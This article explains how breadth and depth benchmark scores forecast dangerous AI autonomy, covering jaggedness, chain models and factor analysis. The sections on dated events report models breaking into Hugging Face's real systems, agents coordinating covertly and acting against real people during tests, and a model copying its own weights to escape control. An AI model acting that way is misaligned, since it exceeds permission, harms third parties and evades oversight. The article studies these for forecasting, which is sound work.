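# Breadth and depth in AI benchmarks, and what each predicts about dangerous autonomy

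## What breadth, depth and autonomy risk mean, and how a score becomes a forecast

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Some benchmarks are exams with known answers, while others give a system a computer and check whether it finished a job. Companies and governments also use the scores as warnings, because a steady rise in a score may show when AI systems will be able to do something dangerous without human help.

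Forecasters disagree about which scores to watch. Some extrapolate from peak performance, such as expert-level mathematics or long software projects. Others look at the range of tasks a system does well, or at how well it handles a task nobody prepared it for. The same system can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Depth, breadth and adaptability

A depth measure is a score for the hardest or longest tasks a system can do in one domain. FrontierMath, for example, has hundreds of mathematics problems that range from undergraduate to research level. A high score on it is strong evidence of mathematical ability but, on its own, very little evidence of anything else. The time horizon is also a depth measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a given probability.

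A breadth measure scores how many different kinds of task a system does adequately. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and turns that definition into such a score, from 0% to 100%. The paper applies the score to GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading models of 2023 and 2025. Both models did well on difficult benchmarks but lacked many of the core abilities it measures.

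Breadth is the share of tasks on which a system's score, s, is at least b, the bar we choose for adequate performance. Raising b can lower breadth even though the system has not changed. An average differs from breadth because it can rise when only a strong skill improves. In principle, this could happen with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model.

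An adaptability measure, such as ARC-AGI-3's set of unfamiliar games without instructions, scores how efficiently a system learns tasks it was not prepared for. Two systems can have the same breadth score but differ in adaptability. For example, both might pass 90 tasks out of 100, one because developers trained it on material resembling all 90, and the other because it works out new tasks as it meets them. The second should do better on unfamiliar tasks, which an agent meets constantly when it has to find its way through a stranger's computer network.

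### The grid of performance against generality

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to separate depth from breadth. It calls depth "performance" and breadth "generality", and sorts systems into a grid. The grid has five levels of performance, plus a level 0 for tools without AI, and two columns for generality. The paper's examples date from September 2023.

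| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
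| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

AlphaFold is deep but narrow. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence better than the world's top scientists, and does nothing else. ChatGPT in 2023 was broad but shallow, since it could attempt almost any text task but did most of them at the lowest level.

A general system's level depends on the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 the leading chatbots already wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but their general level was still Emerging because they were weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. A system can therefore do very well at some tasks without reaching a higher general level.

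Morris and colleagues did not build a test to go with the grid. They left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, though they guessed "a very high percentage" short of 100. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replaced the grid's two columns with five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. They objected that the original grid made generality all or nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents. *OS-MAP* (2025) provides a working test for agents that operate a computer, grading them on five levels of automation and three scopes of task. For general ability, however, existing benchmarks still failed to cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*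 (2026). This is probably one reason so many forecasts rely on depth scores, which are plentiful and go back years.

The grid also counts adaptability as part of breadth, since the general column requires the ability to learn new skills. Morris and colleagues include this requirement because no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. They suspect that this ability could speed up progress on all the others, which is a good argument for scoring it separately.

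"Levels of AGI" puts autonomy on a scale separate from its grid, running from a person doing everything to an AI acting as a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users choose the level. The same model can check spelling in one product and run as an unattended agent in another.

### Jaggedness

Jaggedness means that a system is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. In people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how poorly this holds for language models. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school word problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on the altered problems.

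*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. The model's score on each task is converted to the number of human standard deviations it lies above or below the human average, capped at, say, plus or minus 3 so that one extreme score does not dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values across tasks, so a model that is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount, scores 0.

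The worked example uses two tests. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average of 6.24 (standard deviation 3.5). On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2%. These two values give an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, the next model, improved a little in mathematics and a lot on the puzzles, where it scored 75%. Its performance was stronger overall, with the average of the two values rising from 0.49 to 1.38, and more even, with the index falling to 0.91.

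Two tests are only enough for an illustration. The comparison groups also differ, since the mathematics baseline comes from experts and the puzzle baseline does not. The cap is a bigger problem for judging danger. It gives the same value to a model 3 deviations above the experts at breaking into computers and a model 10 above them, though the difference between them may be what matters.

In the same paper, Morris and colleagues argue that a rising floor of general ability is a leading indicator, a measure that moves before the event it is meant to warn of. They argue this because complex harmful acts need several skills together, and because a higher floor gives specialised skills more to build on. They also concede that someone who watches only the floor could miss a sudden spike, but they offer no data on either point.

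### Four events with dates

Autonomy-related risk is the risk of harm from an AI system acting over many steps without human direction or permission. That definition is too vague for a forecast, which needs an onset, meaning the first date on which somebody observes a defined dangerous ability or act under stated conditions. Four kinds of event come close enough to having an onset that they can be forecast.

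The clearest example is an unaided attack on a realistic network. Realism matters because real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines, while many security tests are single puzzles. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, says that even the expert-level ones test skills in isolation. The institute first built a simulated company network with a 32-step attack, and later a harder one called Zero Energy. The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that reviewers had checked the network's security design, nobody had planted a way in, and the models' cyber safeguards were off. Constantin (2026) reported on 2 December, in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 runs.

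OpenAI calls its own threshold "Critical". A model crosses it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule this out for its coming model Astra. No model could complete the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Depending on the definition, the onset of dangerous hacking ability falls anywhere from spring 2025 to December 2026, and the choice of date can determine whether a benchmark seems to have predicted it.

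Another event is the arrival of agents able to keep running outside their developer's control. Such an agent would have to copy itself to new machines, pay for or steal computing power, and survive attempts to shut it down. The February 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found persistence only in certain laboratory settings. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. Because this event is defined by an ability, a test can reveal it before any agent escapes.

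AI research substantially done by AI is the hardest of the four to put a date on, because "substantially" sets no clear threshold. The share of code written by AI is easy to measure, but it may mean little if people still choose every experiment. One forecasting study that Bengio and colleagues cite used a more precise condition, which is that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. Even then, someone has to run that comparison before anyone can tell that the condition has been met.

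The last event is unauthorised action in use. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports the British AI Security Institute's workable definition of cheating in its tests, which is taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Every model in those cyber tests tried this at least sometimes, so for minor violations it is more useful to forecast how often they happen than when they first happen. The first date matters more for serious violations. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had broken into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later, according to its *Incident Report*, the institute detected agents taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Both cases happened during testing with safeguards reduced or switched off, and the institute saw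 no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere, so they date serious violations in testing but not in ordinary use.

### From score to date

A forecast goes from a score to a trend, from the trend to a chosen threshold, and from the threshold to a date. The arithmetic is short. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems finish software tasks of about 30 minutes 80% of the time, and that this length doubles roughly every seven months. The wait in months is then:

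7 × log₂(threshold length ÷ present length)

Reaching eight-hour tasks, which are sixteen times longer, would take four doublings, or 28 months. Reaching 40-hour tasks would take about 44 months. Their own projection, tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, extrapolates in the same way.

Using the score assumes that it reflects what the system can do outside the test. The score may be too high. The Yale Review recounts that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which suggests it had seen the earlier ones. The score may also be too low, which is the worse error when the ability is dangerous. Results depend on the prompt and on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, and the testers may not have found the right set-up.

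Extending the trend assumes the pace will hold. If the doubling time shrinks from seven months to four, the 28-month wait becomes 16. Some abilities do not follow a trend at all. For example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A benchmark can also saturate, meaning the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them, and after that there is no trend to extend.

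Using a threshold means assuming that a given score corresponds to a given level of danger, and this seems the weakest of the assumptions. On an exponential trend, setting the threshold at the wrong level is a tolerable error, since a threshold ten times too low makes the forecast only 23 months early. Measuring the wrong ability is more serious. If escaping control depends on passing identity checks and a forecaster has plotted the length of coding tasks, changing the threshold won't correct the forecast. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is not a benchmark score, and the company based its August decision on internal evaluations and expert assessments.

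Using the date of the crossing as the date of the event assumes that a system will act soon after it becomes able to. Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control also requires a propensity to use the ability harmfully and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. The lack of either could delay an event for years after scores indicate that it is possible. An event can also happen before any scores are public. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody outside the company could have plotted its scores.

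### What a leading indicator must do

An indicator is useful only if it changes early enough for someone to act. OpenAI based its August announcement on evaluations from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached the night before. It then paused some internal work and tightened security. In that case, direct tests of a dangerous ability gave at most a few days' warning. A general benchmark is worth using if it can give months of warning.

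It must also miss few onsets and raise few false alarms, two goals that conflict. A rule that flags every new model would never miss an onset, but people would be ignoring it within a year. Lowering the threshold on any score gives earlier warning but more false alarms, so a claim that a benchmark "predicted" an event means little without a count of its false alarms. Nobody can calculate these error rates the way a weather service would, because there are only four kinds of event, and most have a single, disputed first date.

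That makes it more important to meet the remaining requirement, that the indicator rank models correctly when they are compared at the same date. Almost every AI score has risen for years, as have the incidents, so the two correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. The date alone would have predicted the incidents of summer 2026 about as well as most benchmarks. Comparing models from the same month removes the shared trend. In the institute's July runs, 9 of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, against 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with five other models. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind, so the exact ratio is not very reliable. Still, a score meant to warn of unauthorised action should let us predict, before such a test, which model will take it most often.

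## Theory: when the weakest skill limits the danger and when the strongest is enough

The structure of a dangerous task determines whether a depth score or a breadth score ranks models better. A model's weakest skill matters most when every step has to go right, and its strongest matters most when any one of several methods will work. Economists have studied both structures for decades, mostly to explain wages and growth, and their mathematics is easy to apply here.

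### Chains and alternative routes

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components. It exploded because the temperature at launch made one kind of component, the O-ring seals, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around cases like this. In simplified form, a job has n steps, a worker succeeds at each with some probability p, and the whole job succeeds with probability

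P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In the chain model, a chain is never more reliable than its weakest step, and usually less, because the other steps sometimes fail too. Raising one step's success probability by one percentage point raises P, the probability that the whole chain succeeds, by one percentage point times the product of the other steps' probabilities. That product is largest for the weakest step, so improving that step helps most.

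Kremer also assumed that quantity cannot replace quality within a chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. This assumption holds better for people than for AI, because a developer can run a model many times on the same step.

In the alternative-routes model any one method is enough. If each route works independently with some probability r, at least one works with probability

P = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₘ)

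A system with one route that works 60% of the time and nine that never work succeeds 60% of the time. A system with ten routes that each work 5% of the time succeeds 40% of the time. Weak routes add up, but one strong route can give a better chance of success than many weak ones combined.

Computer security has both structures. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort from those that depend on the weakest link or on the single best effort. A company that has to secure every server is in the weakest-link case, because each flaw gives an attacker another way in. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links will slow AI's economic benefits but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can do great harm. For example, a bad actor could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering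 to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A person supplies the plan in that example, so it doesn't show that an AI acting alone would need only that one skill.

Most real dangers probably mix the two cases, since each route to harm needs several skills but any one of several routes is enough. A weak skill therefore limits the danger only if every available route needs it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to multiplying capability, autonomy and access into one universal risk figure, because blocking an essential step lowers the risk on one pathway but may leave others open.

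### A ten-step example

Two hypothetical systems face a chain of ten steps. System A succeeds at nine of them with probability 0.99 and at the tenth with probability 0.10. System B succeeds at each of the ten with probability 0.80. A has the higher average success rate, 0.90 against 0.80, and would score far better on most depth measures.

| Conditions | System A (one weak step) | System B (even) |
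|---|---|---|
| One try at each step | 9.1% | 10.7% |
| Up to five tries at the whole chain, from the start each time | 38% | 43% |
| Up to five tries at each step | 41% | 99.7% |
| The same, but each failed try has a 20% chance of ending the attempt | 28% | 61% |
| One try at each step, after help raises one step to 0.99 (A's weak one) | 90% | 13% |

With one try, the two systems are nearly level, and the average ranks them in the wrong order. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) make the same criticism of indices that average how exposed each task in a job is to automation. They argue that when tasks depend on each other, an index should measure the structure of the bottlenecks. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, ranks the two systems correctly, giving A 0.79 and B 0.80.

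Retrying individual steps favours breadth. If each system gets five attempts at a step, B fails a given step about 0.03% of the time, while A fails its weak step 59% of the time. Restarting the whole chain helps both systems about equally, so a harness that saves progress helps B much more than A.

Outside help does more for a system with uneven skills than for one with even skills. If someone fixes A's one weak step, its success rate rises from 9% to 90%, while the same help with one of B's steps barely changes B's success rate. A's average rises only from 0.90 to 0.99, so a forecaster watching the average could easily miss the change.

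*On Jaggedness* (2026), an essay that applies the O-ring model to AI, accounts for the effort that such help takes. If it takes little effort to hand each task to whichever of the person and the AI does it better, output is the product of the better score at every step, and the AI's weak skills hardly matter. If the job is hard to divide, people must hand over whole bundles of tasks, and a bundle that mixes strong and weak steps is much less useful. The position of the weak step also matters. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence in which AI takes over unbroken runs of steps. If A's weak step comes first, a person can do it and leave A to do the other nine unattended, with a 91% chance of success. If it comes in the middle, someone has to step in partway through.

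*On Jaggedness* also calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator, because by the time an uneven system's worst skill reaches human level, its average and best skills will be far above it. Morris and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and see a rising floor of general ability as an early warning. In the example, the floor is a good guide to what each system can do alone. But once a person or another tool can fill the gap, A is dangerous while its floor is still 0.10, and a forecaster watching the floor would notice the danger too late.

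### Do the assumptions hold?

The table assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined a version of this idea using results on 170 tasks of different lengths from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-day tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-day tasks. The fit suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

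Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) reports a reanalysis of METR's data in which every model's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the simple chain predicts, and worse on short ones. The falling failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent gets more reliable as it works. If an agent fails early on the tasks that are beyond it, the tasks still running later will be the easier ones. The data also include almost no measurement of very high reliability, and two curves that fit about equally well give task lengths for 99% success that differ by a factor of 20.

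Other evidence suggests that mistakes lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that in several realistic agent benchmarks, a model becomes more likely to err once its context contains its own earlier errors, an effect called "self-conditioning". *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. The capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. The survey treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed.

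Dependence between steps helps B. If its ten steps always succeeded or failed together, B would complete the chain 80% of the time, while A could never do better than 10%. But a system that fails because it lacks some knowledge will probably fail the same way on all five tries, so dependence between retries hurts B. In the extreme case, retries don't help at all, and the figures return to 10.7% for B and 9.1% for A. This seems to be the most serious reason to doubt the 99.7% figure.

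The system also has to notice its failures. In hacking this is often easy, since a password either works or doesn't. In research, a broken experiment can look like a discovery. Even software tests miss a lot. *The Horizon Gap* cites a study in which nearly 30% of the fixes that passed their tests behaved differently from the human-written fix. An unnoticed failure breaks the chain just as a fatal one does, so the fourth row of the table also describes systems that miss a fifth of their failures. B's success then falls from 99.7% to 61%.

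That row also shows the effect of a penalty. An intruder may set off an alarm or lock an account, which may make a later try impossible. Kremer considers a version of the chain in which workers catch mistakes between stages, and points out that late mistakes do more harm because they waste more finished work. For the same reason, an attacker's weakness at the first step protects its targets much less than weakness at the last. If A's 0.10 is the chance of getting into a network, A can try fifty companies and expect to get into about five, and it then has a 91% chance of finishing at each.

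### Could depth in AI research produce breadth?

So far we have assumed that a system's skills are fixed. But a system that is very good at AI research might build a successor that isn't weak at the limiting step, and depth in one field would then lead to breadth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, a huge acceleration requires automating only AI research, and everything else can be automated later.

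*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it. Better systems would then act as a larger and faster research workforce, which would produce still better systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects this progress to produce models that outdo the best human researchers in basically every important cognitive domain. If this is right, a depth measure for AI research could give earlier warning than any measure of breadth.

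Progress speeds up if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. r is the ratio λ/β, where λ is how strongly progress responds to more research labour and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use estimates of r for three subfields of AI, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. At the average values of λ and β, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

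These estimates are imprecise, and in two of the three subfields the 90% interval reaches well below 1. A bigger limitation here is that the calculation starts after full automation, when research has no weak steps left, so it estimates how fast breadth might follow but not how long one missing skill could delay the start. Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. They cite a theoretical model in which fast enough automation of software and hardware research overcomes the bottlenecks, but only in principle.

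Critics reply that research is itself a broad job. The Epoch AI essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of a researcher's tasks depend on abilities such as agency, handling images as well as text, and staying coherent over long stretches of material. On this view, by the time AI can do the whole job, it can do most other jobs too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed often expected having ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out. Two of them put the difficulty in validation, because a system can generate plenty of ideas but has to tell the good ones from the bad, which again requires noticing failures.

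Some economists expect weak links to slow the production of ideas as they slow the production of goods. Jones describes a growth model, built with Christopher Tonetti, that includes weak links and a feedback loop from automation to new ideas, and concludes that growth could explode, but slowly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that the model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, when in practice companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. This is a good objection, because a developer in the ten-step example gains 0.91 points of success for every point added to A's weak step and has little reason to work on anything else.

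However, directed effort works only on weaknesses that research can fix quickly. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding relied on fast, checkable feedback, while progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower real-world results. Strength in AI research would probably lead first to gains in other skills whose results can be checked quickly, such as hacking. The critics therefore have good reason to doubt that AI will improve rapidly at everything at once, but less reason to doubt an early rise in some of the abilities that matter most for autonomy-related risk.

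### Which model fits each event

An unaided cyberattack is a chain of steps, many of which can be retried. The AI Security Institute's first simulated company network took 32 steps. A system that succeeds at each step with probability 0.80 would finish such a chain less than once in a thousand attempts with one try per step, but 99% of the time with five. Many steps also have alternative routes, since any exploitable flaw will do. In the Hugging Face break-in, Chan and colleagues report, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board, so one agent's success could help the rest. These factors favour breadth on ordinary networks. On a hardened target, one step may need a flaw that nobody has found before, and if repeated tries with ordinary skill won't find it, the outcome depends on depth. People disagree partly because they have different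 targets in mind, and partly because they expect defenders to react to failed tries at different speeds. Nobody can list the steps on an unfamiliar network in advance, so the chance of success also depends on how efficiently a system learns new skills, which is how the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence.

Running outside human control looks most like a pure chain, because the agent has to keep copying itself, getting computing power and surviving, and it can't do without any of the three. Any constant chance of failure will eventually stop a single agent. But a population of copies can grow even if most of them fail, much as an infection spreads, if each copy makes more than one working successor on average before somebody stops it. In early 2026, models could not reliably pass identity checks, but whether those checks still protect anyone depends on whether an agent can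 get around them. An agent that can steal computing power doesn't need to rent it, and a human accomplice could pass the checks for it. People who count those cases as running outside human control will expect it sooner than people who count only agents that had no help.

For AI research done by AI, whether the weakest skill or the strongest matters more depends on how much "substantially" requires. If people fill the gaps, AI's strongest skills are enough to speed the work up a great deal, and this is already happening inside the leading companies. Doing the research without people requires AI to handle every step. In September 2026, GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers could complete in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues. Much of the disagreement about dates is between people who would count AI speeding up research with human help and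 people who are waiting for AI to do the research alone.

Unauthorised action fits the alternative-routes model best, because one violation in one run is enough. If violations occur at a rate of one in a thousand runs, the chance of at least one in a thousand independent runs is 63%. Here a weak skill can add to the danger, because a model that is excellent at getting into systems but poor at judging what its user has permitted is more likely to cause an incident than one that is mediocre at both. *On Jaggedness* gives the similar example of a model that is good at explaining bioweapons but bad at evaluating moral intent. The chain model can't represent this, because it treats a weaker skill as always reducing the danger. Serious violations such as the Hugging Face break-in still require a chain of successful steps, so people who worry mainly about those have more reason to track breadth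 than people who count every breach of the rules.

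## Statistical studies of how benchmark scores move together

Forecasters need separate breadth and depth scores only if a model's strongest skill can be much better than its weakest. If every model that was good at mathematics were equally good at everything else, both scores would rank models in the same order, and forecasters could use whichever was easier to collect. Psychologists have studied how abilities vary together in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now apply psychologists' methods to AI benchmark scores.

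### Factor analysis

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test item. Here the test-takers are AI models and the items are benchmarks. When the columns rise and fall together, a few unobserved quantities, called factors, may be enough to reproduce most of the table. With only one factor, the equation is

z = λg + e

Here z is a model's score on a benchmark, in standard deviations from the average. The variable g is the model's standing on the general factor, the single dimension that best explains why scores on different benchmarks rise together. The loading, λ, is how strongly the benchmark depends on g, and e is the part of the score specific to that benchmark.

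The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings, so two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 correlate at 0.81. If e were always zero, a model's score on any benchmark would give its rank on all the others. Depth and breadth measures would also give the same forecast, once someone had worked out which score on each corresponds to the danger.

Real tables of benchmark scores come fairly close to this. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reviews several earlier studies. *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models. Its general factor correlated at about 0.6 with model size, measured by number of parameters. *Quantifying Construct Validity in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found a general factor that accounted for 72%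 of the variation the benchmarks shared and also tracked size. After Kearns removed from each score what size alone would predict, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the apparent general ability, but most of the correlation remained.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used a related technique, principal component analysis, which summarises all the variation in a table of scores, including variation specific to one benchmark. A few components were enough to forecast how well models would perform as agents.

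Researchers disagree more about how many further factors exist. Zhu cites one study that found three across 29 models and 27 tasks, and another that found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The count depends partly on the rule for when to stop adding factors.

### Two tests that disagree

Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that exams don't. Of the twelve benchmarks in the study, four were of this kind. One covers professional tasks, one covers command-line jobs, and two cover multi-step tasks with software tools, one of them in banking. These four are also the closest of the twelve to what an unsupervised agent has to do, so the answer matters for autonomy-related risk.

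The scores come from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in the same way. Zhu captured the leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and kept 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for how much it reasons. The main results are based on the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

The general factor is very strong in this table. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. The largest dimension accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks, or 79% of the total. The second accounted for only 0.91 benchmarks' worth, less than the 1.57 that random numbers in a table of the same size can easily produce, so only one factor met Zhu's rule. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share.

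Release date also accounted for about half of the variation between models on that factor (R² = 0.505). A shared trend over time can produce a sizeable correlation by itself. If release date accounts for half the variation in mathematical skill and half the variation in hacking skill, and nothing else connects them, the two skills will still correlate at 0.5.

Zhu therefore adjusted every benchmark for release date and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3, so with so few models the drop might be due to chance. The drop grew to 24.1 points when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. Zhu points out that adjusting for date also removes real progress, because newer models are better. But the adjusted figure is the relevant one for comparing models released in the same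 month.

After the adjustment, the three factors look like agentic work, academic knowledge and hard reasoning. CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, loads 0.99 on hard reasoning and 0.02 on agentic work. Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line jobs, has almost exactly the opposite pattern. This is the study's clearest sign that a depth measure and the skills of an autonomous agent can diverge. The evidence is tentative because Zhu's own rule doesn't support extracting three factors. The hard reasoning and agentic factors also still correlate at 0.67, so each accounts for about 45% of the variation in the other.

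Zhu's other test was predictive. It hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict the hidden scores from the remaining eleven benchmarks. Release timing and model size alone predicted 46% of the variation. The plain average of the eleven benchmarks predicted 77%, and three factors predicted 81%. The gain over the average is small but unlikely to be chance, with an improvement in mean squared error of 0.037 and a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. (The first factor on its own predicted only 11%, so the average is the fair rival.)

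The structural test detects no separate factor for economic work, but the predictive test detects useful information that a single index leaves out. Zhu attributes this difference to the tests' different standards and to the sample of 96 models, which is small for the structural test but large enough for the predictive one.

Three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks better than the average did when Zhu used either of two linear methods, but worse, and by a much larger margin, when Zhu used either of two methods based on decision trees. The tree methods were also less accurate overall and usually need more data than 96 models provide, so the linear result is probably the better guide. Zhu did not try hiding all four economic benchmarks at once, so it is unclear how much the others helped in predicting each one.

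Predictions that are accurate on average can still be badly wrong about one model. A version of Grok 4.3 without reasoning beat its predicted score on the professional tasks by 1.14 standard deviations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick fell short of theirs. Such errors matter when forecasting the first dangerous model, which may itself be an outlier.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

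Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes a single factor from the start. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method and said openly that one number cannot really capture a model's abilities. They chose it for simplicity, to see whether it would be informative anyway. The formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Because C is the same on every benchmark, the formula can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

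The slope sets how fast scores rise around that midpoint. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13 more. A sudden jump on a steep benchmark may therefore reflect ordinary progress in capability.

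Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the values of C, D and α that minimized the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI now fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

They also checked whether this breadth index could predict a depth measure, METR's time horizon. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, explained 75%, and the median among 18 single benchmarks was 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, predicted worse than guessing the average, which is surprising because the time horizon is based largely on software tasks. FrontierMath explained 97%,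 but on only about ten models. All of these figures are higher partly because time horizons and capability scores have both risen for years.

In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced this fitting method with a Bayesian one, which returns a range of plausible values for each model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) cites better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for the change. The new method starts from wide, flat assumptions about capability and difficulty, and treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, which only covers values between 0 and 1. The spread of this distribution is widest when the expected score is 50% and shrinks towards either end. A model's published ECI is the mean of its range.

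The change shifted scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They also report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities assume that "more capable" means a higher C, and don't account for the possibility that a single number is the wrong way to compare two models.

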